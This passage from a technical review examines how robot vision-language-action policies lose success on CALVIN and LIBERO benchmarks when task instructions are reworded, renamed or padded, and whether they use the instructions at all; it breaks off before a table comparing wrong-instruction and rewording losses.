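1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a brief task name, such as "open_drawer", with a request for instructions that challenge the robot's understanding of language.
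2. It writes five sets of instructions, and a program keeps the set whose sentences differ most from each other according to CLIP.
3. The robot policy attempts the task with each instruction in that set, and the simulator checks whether it succeeds.
4. The instructions that failed go into the next request as examples, and the loop repeats.

For CALVIN, Karnik and colleagues generated ten instructions for each of 27 tasks and repeated the loop up to three times. They mainly targeted 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy that encodes instructions with a pretrained CLIP encoder. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts with CALVIN's own instructions and 53% with the generated ones. Instructions developed against this policy also lowered the success rate of GR-1, so their effect was not specific to one network.

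The researchers also had GPT-4o rephrase the benchmark's instructions without searching for failures. Success was 66.9%, a drop of about 23 points. RoboFlamingo lost about as much on its first instruction, though the policy and the rewordings were different. The 66.9% result is a better estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording than the 53% result, because the loop selects for failure.

The method had a larger effect outside CALVIN. On RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with templated instructions, 3D Diffuser Actor's success rate fell from 79% to 3%, even without repeating the loop. OpenVLA, which was trained on recordings of real robots, was tested on picking up a Coke can in the SimplerEnv simulator. Its success rate fell from 76.0% with the benchmark's one instruction to 30.8% with generated ones.

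Karnik and colleagues suggest that the policy did so badly on RLBench because it had trained on templates, whereas CALVIN's training sentences came from people. This fits the idea that templates encourage a policy to use sentences as keys, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how well their rewritten instructions preserve the original meaning. One RLBench training instruction is to put a lid "on the white jar". The generated version mentions a jar lid but no colour, so it may not identify the jar in a scene with more than one. A fairer test would be to train the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with templated sentences and once with human ones.

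### Rewording the task or changing it

In one example from Embodied Red Teaming, 3D Diffuser Actor can open CALVIN's drawer when told to "open the drawer", but it never succeeded when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". Karnik and colleagues point to the adverb "gently", which has no counterpart in CALVIN's instructions, and to "towards yourself", which addresses the robot as if it were a person.

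The instruction also doesn't mention a drawer. It describes only the movement, so the robot has to work out which object to move, and CALVIN's sliding door has a handle too (one of the training instructions for it begins "grasp the door handle"). A person looking at the desk would probably realise that only the drawer can be pulled outwards, so the request is reasonable, but it requires an inference that "slide the drawer open" would not. The failure shows that the policy can't make this inference from this sentence, but it might still follow an instruction that only replaced "open" with a synonym.

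Karnik and colleagues list the instruction with the lowest success rate for each of several tasks, and some of these are plainly defective:

| Intended task | Generated instruction | Success | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the light bulb | Move so as to "reach the button and press it to turn off the bulb" | 0% | A switch controls the bulb, and the button controls the LED |
| Push a block into the drawer | "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." | 7.29% | Does not mention a block |
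| Turn off the LED | "Find the light source and suppress its glow." | 9.47% | The desk has two lights |
| Move the sliding door right | "Drag the adjustable slider all the way to the right." | 3.13% | Unusual name for the door |
| Push the red block to the right | "Shift the red cube so it is positioned further right." | 6.32% | None |

A policy that followed the first two instructions exactly would fail the simulator's check. The last instruction is a fair rewording, but the policy still failed in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers relied on the picture and the prompt to keep instructions feasible, and this evidently did not always work.

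The Coke can instructions have a similar problem. In three of the seven published failures, the robot was told only to grasp, grip or reach for the can, although success requires picking it up. But OpenVLA succeeded with one instruction that mentioned only a secure grasp, and failed with "Navigate to the table and lift the can without knocking it over". So missing steps can't explain all of its failures, and Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in them.

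Hao and colleagues found that 3D Diffuser Actor succeeded in only 50% of attempts at pushing a block left or right, which they attribute to the unfamiliar instruction. Success rose to 85% when a large vision-language model marked where the arm should go. However, pushing blocks is also one of CALVIN's harder movements. In the standard test, GR-1 pushed the blue block left in 84.1% of attempts but right in only 53.6%, and a difference that large between directions is more likely to come from the movement than from the wording. The vision-language model may have helped with either the movement or the unfamiliar wording.

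### Few newer tests

Few CALVIN evaluations from 2025 and 2026 vary the wording, and the scores of 4.80 and 4.50 are for the standard sentences. Some newer versions of the benchmark change the instructions in other ways. *RationalVLA* (2025) tests policies on defective instructions, and *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) replaces sentences with photographs, text inside images, and videos. Much of the recent work on paraphrases, including that of Li, Tan and colleagues, uses LIBERO instead.

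*OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It combines 3D Diffuser Actor with the vision-language model LLaVA and tests the result on ABC→D with "enriched" instructions. It does not report how many rewordings were used or where they came from.

LLaVA reads the instruction and a camera image, followed by one extra token. Its output for that token replaces the CLIP encoding that the policy would normally receive. LLaVA's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the token, a small connecting layer and the policy. The fullest version also trains the token's output to predict the robot's next movements.

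| System | First instruction, standard | First instruction, reworded | Chain length, standard | Chain length, reworded | Chain length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 92.2% | 65.2% | 3.27 | 1.42 | 57% |
| With LLaVA | 92.2% | 71.3% | 3.30 | 1.72 | 48% |
| With LLaVA and movement prediction | 93.3% | 78.9% | 3.45 | 2.26 | 34% |

The policy alone lost 27 points on the first instruction, close to the 23 points Karnik and colleagues measured for the same policy. Adding LLaVA made almost no difference with standard wording but helped with rewordings, so the standard test would have missed most of the benefit. Movement prediction also helped more with rewordings, raising chain length by 0.54, compared with 0.15 with standard wording. Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit of movement prediction mainly to better actions, but better actions alone should have helped about as much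 in the standard test.

### Small frozen encoders and large models

A large pretrained model doesn't by itself make a policy robust to rewording. With standard wording, RoboFlamingo completed an average of one more task per chain than HULC, which uses a small frozen sentence encoder. With reworded instructions, RoboFlamingo averaged 1.85 tasks and HULC 1.82. Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that RoboFlamingo was more sensitive to rewording because its training changed the vectors for individual words. When they froze those vectors, its average on reworded instructions rose to 2.12 tasks.

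Freezing the encoder doesn't fully explain how well a policy handles reworded instructions either. GR-1 used a frozen CLIP encoder, which Wu and colleagues credit for its results, along with the varied language in its video training. But it still lost more of its chain length than HULC. RT-1 also used a pretrained sentence encoder and lost the most. The policies also differ in training data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one part.

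Frozen encoders can also fail to distinguish instructions with different meanings. In Mees and colleagues' original experiments, the policy sometimes handled a block correctly but chose red instead of blue, or the reverse. They noted that language models give similar encodings to sentences that mention red and sentences that mention blue.

Fine-tuning can also destroy much of a large model's general knowledge. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, RoboFlamingo's vision-language model answered 40.9% correctly before robot training and 4.1% afterwards. When Li, Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary image and question data into the robot training, the model still scored 36.4%. Yet the resulting policy had a chain length of only 1.73 on reworded instructions, slightly below the original RoboFlamingo's. A model can evidently keep its general knowledge of language and images without using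 it to control the robot.

Cui and colleagues compared ways of training LLaVA in a more direct test, but on only 100 chains. Fine-tuning it gave the best chain length with standard wording, 3.53, but only 1.74 with rewordings. Training only the extra token gave 3.45 and 2.13. This suggests that fine-tuning on CALVIN's sentences improves the benchmark score but makes the policy less robust to rewording. The evidence is weak, because chance alone can easily shift an average over 100 chains by 0.2, and the version with only the token trained scored 1.72 on the full 1,000 chains.

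Freezing LLaVA entirely did worse still, with a chain length of 1.46 on rewordings, about the same as the policy without LLaVA. In that version, training pushed the signal from LLaVA to match CLIP's encoding of the instruction, so the larger model could hardly improve on CLIP.

LLaVA seems to help the most complete system mostly by interpreting the instruction. When it ran once every 60 policy steps instead of once every 10, chain length on reworded instructions fell only from 2.26 to 2.20. Cui and colleagues also found that its output mainly encoded the object, action and direction named in the instruction, and hardly changed when they moved a block during the task.

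## How much do robot models lose when a LIBERO task is reworded?

Unlike CALVIN, LIBERO has only one wording of each task, and its standard test reuses that wording. OpenVLA's developers released a separate policy for each of LIBERO's four standard task sets, so each policy learned from only ten sentences. Models such as π0.5 were trained on all four sets together, but still learned from only forty sentences.

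Since late 2025, several groups have replaced those sentences at test time. The effects they measured range from zero to 98 points, depending on the policy, the tasks and the change to the sentence.

### Object words and action words

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues released LIBERO-Para, which contains 4,092 rewordings of LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions. They chose LIBERO-Goal because the scene doesn't reveal the task there. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rewordings and checked them against a set of rules. They vary in two ways:

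- **Object.** An object can keep its name, gain a descriptive word ("kitchen stove") or get a new name. The new name is either a common synonym, such as "range" for "stove", or a looser term that fits the context, such as "vessel" for "bowl".
- **Action.** The action can change in ten ways. Three affect single words, for example by adding "carefully". Two restructure the sentence, as in "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer". The other five make the request indirect, for example by turning it into a question or a hint.

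This gives 43 types of rewording, with about 100 sentences each. Three types change only the object, 10 change only the action and 30 change both. Kim and colleagues tested seven versions of five models, with five attempts per sentence. The table's last column is a weighted score, explained below.

| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Points lost | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 69.2 |
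| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four sets | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 52.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 32.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 36.1 |

A model's standard score is a poor guide to how much it loses when a task is reworded. VLA-Adapter has the second-highest score on LIBERO-Goal but loses more than half of its successes. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks barely changed its loss. π0.5 did worse on both the standard and reworded tests when its vision-language part was frozen, and it also lost half of its successes, although freezing might have been expected to protect its knowledge of synonyms.

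Most of the loss comes from renaming objects. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower when a rewording renamed an object than when it kept the original name. For the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on Goal, the gap was 48.3 points. About 52% of the rewordings rename an object, so this gap implies that the model succeeded roughly 90% of the time with the original nouns and 42% with new ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest that verbs matter less because a robot can do only a few things with each object. In LIBERO-Goal, a noun such as "rack" can identify the task by itself.

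Indirect requests also lower success. Average success across all seven versions was 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same, 66–70% when single words changed, 57–63% when the sentence was restructured and about 48% for questions and hints. These averages seem to cover every kind of object wording, because the same models average 95% on the original instructions. Success was lowest, at 30.4%, when a hint used a common synonym for the object.

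### A score that gives more credit for distant rewordings

A success rate gives the same credit for "carefully turn on the stove" as for "Is the range hot yet?". Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, which weights each success by how far the rewording is from the original:

1. Keyword similarity, S_K, compares the words that carry meaning. For each such word in the original, a program finds the most similar word in the rewording, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. S_K is the average of these similarities.
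2. Structural similarity, S_T, compares the grammar. The program draws each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. S_T is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the combined size of the two trees.
3. The distance is 1 − (S_K + S_T)/2.
4. A success earns the distance, and a failure earns nothing.

"Carefully turn on the stove" has a distance of 0.06, "turn on the range" 0.36 and "Is the range hot yet?" 0.65. A success on the question therefore earns about eleven times as much credit as a success on the "carefully" version. The published scores are well above these distances, so they are presumably percentages of the maximum possible credit.

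Each model's PRIDE score is 6 to 10 points below its success rate, which confirms that the models fail more often on distant rewordings. But PRIDE ranks the seven versions in the same order as success rate, so it adds little to the comparison. It also gives the most weight to the rewordings whose meaning is least certain. For example, a robot asked "Is the range hot yet?" could reasonably answer and leave the stove alone.

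### Later results on LIBERO-Para

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly available systems on LIBERO-Para, three times each. Four are VLAs, and the other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which build on models that learn to predict video. They compare each result with the system's average over all four standard LIBERO task sets. Because LIBERO-Para contains only LIBERO-Goal tasks, the losses below are relative to each system's LIBERO-Goal score instead.

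| System | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0* | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | 97.9% | 75.7% | 22.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.9% | 71.3% | 26.6 |
| Cosmos Policy* | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 |

The asterisks mark systems for which Wang and colleagues could not yet confirm that their setup followed the official one. The best result, 82.2%, is marked, so it is less certain than the unmarked ones. However, the results for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are both within 0.3 points of Kim and colleagues' results, which suggests that the test is highly repeatable.

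A much smaller policy has since done about as well as the best of these systems. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports a score of 81.1% on reworded tasks for a model that has a quarter of a billion parameters and separates language understanding from action control. The model lost only 10.3 points, partly because it started from a lower score of 91.4% on LIBERO-Goal. It attempted each rewording only once, but with about 4,000 rewordings this adds little uncertainty to the average.

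### The cost of one rewording

LIBERO-Para covers only LIBERO-Goal, but two other studies reworded the instructions in all four standard sets. In October 2026, Li and colleagues told a language model to reword the instructions without changing any object, attribute or spatial relation. They gave each policy a single rewording for a whole attempt and compared the result with an attempt from the same starting position using the training instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial, rewording lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%.

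In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) asked five crowd workers to rephrase each instruction, telling them only to keep its meaning, and discarded versions that changed it. They tested OpenVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and UniAct, a model with half a billion parameters.

The table shows how many points each policy lost. The rows that list a language model as the writer come from Li and colleagues, and the others come from Moskalenko and colleagues.

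| Policy | Writer | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | language model | 38.0 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenVLA | crowd workers | 27.3 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 15.7 |
| UniAct | crowd workers | 28.5 | 41.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| π0 | crowd workers | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | language model | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| π0.5 | language model | 1.2 | gained 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

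The newer policies lose far less than OpenVLA. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, only the losses on LIBERO-Goal are clearly larger than chance would explain, which is related to how much each policy needs the instruction. Each crowd-worker figure comes from 150 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

OpenVLA lost less with human rewordings in every set. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues deliberately chose rewordings that differed from each other as much as possible, and used only three per task. The gap probably isn't because people write easier sentences than language models. Moskalenko and colleagues also had the language model DeepSeek V3 reword the same instructions, and success averaged over their three policies and four task sets was 60.3% with human rewordings and 60.8% with DeepSeek's.

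With so few rewordings, the result for a single task can depend heavily on which ones were used. When the bowl was in the top drawer of the cabinet, OpenVLA's success fell from 72% to 16% with rewording. When the bowl was on the cookie box, success was 84% with either wording. Even with only 25 attempts per task, chance can't explain a contrast that large. If the ten tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for the average loss of 38 points is about 22 to 53 points.

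Li and colleagues also compared kinds of rewording on LIBERO-Spatial. OpenVLA lost 14.8 points when only some words changed, as in "retrieve the black bowl", 28.8 points when the sentence contained typing errors or odd capitals, and 28.0 points when the phrasing was conversational, with polite openings and filler.

The largest loss, 48.0 points, came from restructured sentences, such as "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate". These sentences keep the names of the objects, so renamed objects can't fully explain OpenVLA's failures. In LIBERO-Spatial, though, the nouns alone may not identify the task, since the sentence has to distinguish two identical bowls.

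### Changing a single word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of instructions that differ by one edit but have very different success rates. They had a language model propose pairs based on the scores of earlier rewordings, then tested π0.5 on each instruction in 50 arrangements of the scene. In one task, π0.5 turned on the stove in every attempt when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

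These examples come from a search for large differences, so they don't show the effect of a typical edit. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs and kept those with a gap of at least 18 points that was significant at the 5% level. They did not correct for the number of comparisons and estimate that about 21 pairs would pass the significance test by chance. Chance could account for some of the smaller gaps, but not for a fall from 50 successes to 1.

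Large gaps appeared in 44% of the pairs for tasks from the fine-tuning data, compared with 5% for other LIBERO tasks. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that success on the fine-tuned tasks depends on memorised phrases. There was also less room for a large gap on the other tasks, because the policy succeeded only about 50% of the time whether the wording was original, natural or convoluted.

In one pair, the reworded instruction worked better. π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but in only 6% of attempts with "turn on the stove". "Turn on the stove" is a training instruction from LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 hardly ever fails, so this test presumably used a different scene with a stove. If so, the familiar instruction may have triggered the motion π0.5 had learned for the LIBERO-Goal scene, while the new one did not. Watts and Cui don't explain the result, so this is only a guess.

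Ordinary rewordings had a much smaller effect. On ten fine-tuned tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of attempts with the original instructions. With natural rewordings written by a vision-language model, it succeeded in 93.6% of attempts on ten such tasks. Deliberately convoluted rewordings reduced its success rate to 47%.

### Conflicting accounts of LIBERO-PRO

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with changed objects, positions, surroundings and instructions. The instruction changes include paraphrases that keep the task the same. The benchmark's well-known drops in success rate, from above 90% to zero, came mainly from moving objects or changing the task rather than from paraphrases.

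Later papers cite LIBERO-PRO for opposite findings about rewording. Li and colleagues say it reports a collapse under minimal rewording, whereas Watts and Cui say it finds that paraphrases leave success intact. The LIBERO-PRO paper, by Zhou and colleagues, supports both readings. Its introduction reports severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing, but its results section says the policies appeared stable when instructions changed and calls this stability illusory.

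They call it illusory because a policy can also succeed with a meaningless instruction. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. This task is from LIBERO-Object, where a policy can largely infer the task from the scene, so success with a paraphrase there is weak evidence that the policy understood the paraphrase.

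### Wordy and noisy instructions

People also add remarks that have nothing to do with the task. Moskalenko and colleagues put extra words before or after the unchanged instruction. The table shows success on LIBERO-Goal, averaged over the two positions.

| Added text | Example | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| One word | "moreover" | 67.6% | 91.6% |
| 3–5 unrelated words | "nostalgia strikes after dinner" | 43.5% | 77.9% |
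| 7–10 unrelated words | "the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy mood" | 18.9% | 44.8% |
| Description of an object | "padlock are made of metal" | 30.4% | 68.8% |
| Impossible command | "bite into the soft plum" | 28.0% | 59.6% |
| Location of an object | "the bowl is in the basket" | 25.5% | 55.6% |

Longer additions hurt performance more, and short additions that resemble a robot command hurt it more than short unrelated ones. OpenVLA lost 34 points when the addition was "Nostalgia strikes after dinner", which contains no word from any LIBERO-Goal instruction. A program that searched for keywords such as "wine" and "rack" would have ignored it. OpenVLA seems to respond at least partly to the sentence as a whole, so even irrelevant words can change the behaviour it selects.

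The test is somewhat artificial. LIBERO's instructions have no punctuation or capitals, and the researchers matched that style, so the policy received run-on sentences such as "bite into the soft plum put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". A person would probably work out what to do, but might hesitate.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests GR00T N1.7 with mild, medium and severe versions of each change. The model's success rate fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors became more severe. With paraphrases, it stayed between 61% and 62% at all three levels, and it was almost as steady when the instruction contained distracting text. Paraphrases rated more severe are evidently not always harder for the policy.

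### Why the measured losses differ so much

The results for π0.5 depend a lot on the choice of rewordings. All the tests below used tasks in a LIBERO simulator and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO.

| Change to the instruction | Comparison wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rewordings, ten fine-tuned tasks | 97% | 94% |
| Rewordings that keep object names, LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 90% |
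| LIBERO-Para, about half with renamed objects | 98% | 71% |
| Convoluted rewordings, ten fine-tuned tasks | 97% | 47% |
| "Hot plate" for "stove", found by search | 100% | 2% |

How much OpenVLA-OFT loses depends on whether the rewordings keep the object names. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal, while the version trained on the same tasks lost 33.2 points on LIBERO-Para's rewordings. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their rule that rewordings must keep every object reference.

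The success rates in the two studies fit this explanation well. LIBERO-Para's results imply a success rate of about 90% on sentences that keep the original nouns, and Li and colleagues measured 89.6%. The studies thus agree on how much performance drops when everything except the object names is reworded. LIBERO-Para's larger loss comes from the other half of its sentences, which change the nouns.

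Models can also rank differently on different tests of language robustness. Wang and colleagues ran their six systems on both LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that includes changes to the instruction. Average success was 84% under those changes and 71% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second of six under the LIBERO-Plus instruction changes but fifth on LIBERO-Para.

According to *See What Matters* (2026), LIBERO-Plus uses language models to add distracting context to instructions or change how much reasoning they require, which is different from replacing nouns. It covers all four standard task sets, including those where a policy can often succeed without the instruction. A single figure for "language robustness" therefore means little without a description of how the instructions were reworded and which tasks were tested.

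### Are the rewordings faithful?

The main objection to these figures is that some rewordings may change the task, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. The author who checked the 240 rewordings by Li and colleagues rejected 78. On LIBERO-Spatial, 43% of OpenVLA's attempts had used a rejected rewording.

When Li and colleagues counted only the accepted rewordings, OpenVLA's loss fell from 38.0 to 35.7 points on LIBERO-Spatial and from 36.8 to 31.8 on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT's loss on LIBERO-Goal fell from 10.4 to 8.6, and π0.5's hardly changed. The rejected rewordings therefore increased some of the losses, but the policies also failed on sentences that the author considered equivalent.

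The author judged each rewording by a strict standard, which was that a robot that did exactly what the original instruction asked must also have done exactly what the rewording asked. The author did not know which type of rewording each sentence was, but did know the study's hypotheses. Another person might have used a stricter or looser standard, and a second set of judgements would show how much the result depends on that choice.

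Kim and colleagues got a far more favourable result for LIBERO-Para. Fifteen people compared a random sample of 205 rewordings with the originals. Of these, 204 were accepted by a majority and 183 by at least twelve people. Most of the disagreement was over rewordings phrased as statements, suggestions or other indirect requests.

Part of the contrast comes from the question Kim and colleagues asked, which was whether the rewording would lead to the same successful behaviour in the LIBERO-Goal scene. "Vessel" can refer to the bowl there because the scene has few other candidates, even though the words aren't equivalent in general. This is a reasonable standard for a robot that can see the scene, but the check was lenient because the annotators saw the original instruction next to the rewording, so they already knew the intended task. A better check would show people only the scene and the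 new sentence and ask them to choose among the ten tasks.

Some of LIBERO-Para's rules are also questionable. The prompt for common synonyms gives "cup" as a replacement for "bowl", though a cup is a different kind of object. Another rule excludes "dish" because it could mean either the plate or the bowl.

Even so, bad rewordings can't explain most of the loss. About 11% of the sampled sentences fall below the stricter threshold. If all such sentences were unfair and OpenVLA-OFT failed every one of them across the benchmark, excluding them would raise the success rate of the version trained on Goal from 64.7% to about 72%, still 25 points below its score on the original instructions.

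### Is "hot plate" a fair name for the stove?

The simulator's name for the object is "flat stove". It is a small, flat cooker on a table, so "hot plate" describes it at least as well as "stove" does. Watts and Cui manually removed eight of their 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the losing word could refer to more than one object in the scene, but they kept this one.

The phrase "hot plate" could still be confusing because the LIBERO-Goal scene also contains a plate. In "switch on the hot plate", the verb resolves the ambiguity because dishes can't be switched on, so the sentence is a fair test of whether a policy combines the verb with the noun. But in "put the bowl on the hot plate", the phrase could mean a plate that is hot. Because of this ambiguity, the 0% success that Watts and Cui found with "hot plate" as a destination is less clearly a failure of the policy.

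"Hot plate" is also an unusually bad case. Kim and colleagues list an average success of about 72% for rewordings that only swap in a common synonym, such as "turn on the range". When Watts and Cui used a language model to rewrite instructions before π0.5 received them, changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by an average of 45 points. Those words occurred in only about 9 of 200 natural rewordings, so they have little effect on the average. But the gain shows that π0.5 could turn on the stove in many of the attempts it had failed if the instruction used the familiar noun.

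## Why do some policies lose nothing when the instruction is reworded?

When Li and colleagues reworded LIBERO's instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost at most 4 points on three of the four standard task sets. These policies may have recognised the new sentences as requests for the same task, or they may hardly have used the instruction, in which case almost any text would have worked. A rewording test gives the same result either way, so researchers have also tried removing the instruction, replacing it with nonsense and swapping in another task's instruction.

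### When the scene identifies the task

In LIBERO-Object, each arrangement of objects goes with only one task and one sentence, so for the training data

p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o)

The observation o predicts the action a just as well without the instruction ℓ, so a policy that learns from the images alone can reach the same training loss as one that also uses the instruction.

In *MaIL*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on three LIBERO task sets without instructions, then repeated the training with instructions encoded by CLIP. Their main aim was to compare two kinds of network. The table shows the results for one of their policies, a transformer that receives the last five observations.

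| Demonstrations per task | Instructions | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 81.2% | 41.5% | 34.8% |
| 10 | yes | 86.4% | 61.8% | 43.1% |
| 50 | no | 95.2% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| 50 | yes | 95.5% | 83.6% | 82.6% |

With all 50 demonstrations, instructions made no real difference on Object and added about 9 points on Spatial and Long. The gain on Spatial was modest even though the instruction has to distinguish two identical bowls. The bowls stand in different places in different tasks, so their arrangement usually shows which one to pick up.

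A policy trained with instructions can also succeed when they don't identify the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command, such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Object, 79.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and 69.4% on LIBERO-Long, but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

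### LIBERO-Plus and the claim that models ignore language

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change to LIBERO, such as new camera angles, different lighting and rewritten instructions. Some rewritten instructions described objects instead of naming them, so "plate" became "the flat surface used for holding food".

Rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, less than any other change except new backgrounds. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the models generalise well across wordings, they rely on a few keywords, or they make little use of the instruction. They thought the second explanation unlikely, because OpenVLA-OFT lost little even when the rewriting replaced the keywords. They then ran two more tests.

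In the first test, the models received a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. The second test changed both the object named in the instruction and the success check, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and success fell nearly to zero. In nearly all the attempts examined, the robot still fetched the original object. In one case, the instruction named the butter and the robot picked up the alphabet soup.

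Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions. This is convincing for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object but too broad as a general claim. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when the instructions were rewritten, which couldn't have happened if it ignored them. Fei and colleagues also report that a blank instruction clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the other tests on LIBERO-Goal, where models almost always fail without a usable instruction.

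### Extreme changes to the instruction in VIMA-Bench

Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, found a similar pattern outside LIBERO, in transformer policies tested on VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The policies withstood extreme changes to the instruction but were vulnerable to changes in their observations.

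A policy that relies on the instruction should fail when a change destroys the instruction's meaning, so unchanged performance after such a change should not be counted as robustness. Parekh and colleagues see a risk that the policies had overfitted to spurious correlations, and recommend designing models that are more sensitive to the content of their inputs.

Some of the VIMA results may have a less worrying explanation. Parekh and colleagues point out that VIMA-Bench instructions can contain pictures, such as an image of the object to pick up or of the finished scene. So even when the words make no sense, a policy might ignore them and identify the task from the pictures.

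### New tasks in familiar scenes

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) argues that policies can ignore language on LIBERO because the benchmark usually has only one task per layout. Its scenes contain other objects to pick up and other places to put them, so Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for the existing scenes and checked in the simulator that each was possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on LIBERO's 40 standard tasks and 21.4% of attempts on the new ones.

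| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | 13 | 0% |
| Description that picks out one of several identical objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts that required a new destination. One likely reason is that in LIBERO-Spatial, for example, the bowl always goes on the plate, so a policy can learn the tasks without using the end of the sentence.

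The results for new objects suggest that π0.5 doesn't ignore language entirely. Its success on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 80%, whereas a policy that always fetched the original object would have scored zero on all of them. Failures on these tasks are harder to interpret than failures in a rewording test. π0.5 had no demonstrations of the new tasks, so it might have used the instruction correctly and still been unable to carry it out.

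Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned π0.5 on some of the new tasks. With a single new task, success rose from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy trained on one task doesn't need the instruction either. With five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. With all 40 original tasks included, it reached only 4%. Hou and Zhao call this dilution. The original data consist mostly of scenes with one task each, so adding them brings back the incentive to rely on the image.

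Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders studied the effect of layout more directly in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026). A simulated robot arm had to pick up one of five objects, with instructions from the template "grasp the [object]". In the easiest version, each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 cm, about as much variation as in LIBERO. SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, succeeded in 90% of attempts in this version and 2% when the objects could be anywhere on the table.

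Most of that drop probably has little to do with language. SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts when there was one object on the table and its position was random, even though the policy didn't need the instruction in that case.

Another experiment by Emukpere and colleagues gives better evidence. During training, each object appeared in three of five regions, and they then tested SmolVLA with the object in the other two. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of attempts with familiar pairs of object and region, and in none with new pairs. The gripper ended up within 5 cm of the named object in every attempt with a familiar pair, but in only 2% of attempts with a new one.

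SmolVLA must have used the instruction in the familiar cases, because all five objects were on the table and only the instruction identified the target. It seems to have linked each name to the places where that object had appeared in training. A regular layout in training can therefore distort what a policy learns from a word, even when the policy needs that word to identify the target. Rewording might still affect such a policy, because it would not have linked an unfamiliar name to any place.

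### The wrong-instruction test on all four task sets

Li and colleagues ran the wrong-instruction test with three policies on all four standard task sets. They always took the wrong instruction from the same task set, and compared each attempt with one that started from the same position but used the correct instruction.

The table combines these results with the losses from rewording. Reliance is the share of success that is lost when the policy gets the wrong instruction. The last column divides the points lost to rewording by the points lost to the wrong instruction. It is blank where the wrong instruction lowered success by less than 10 points.

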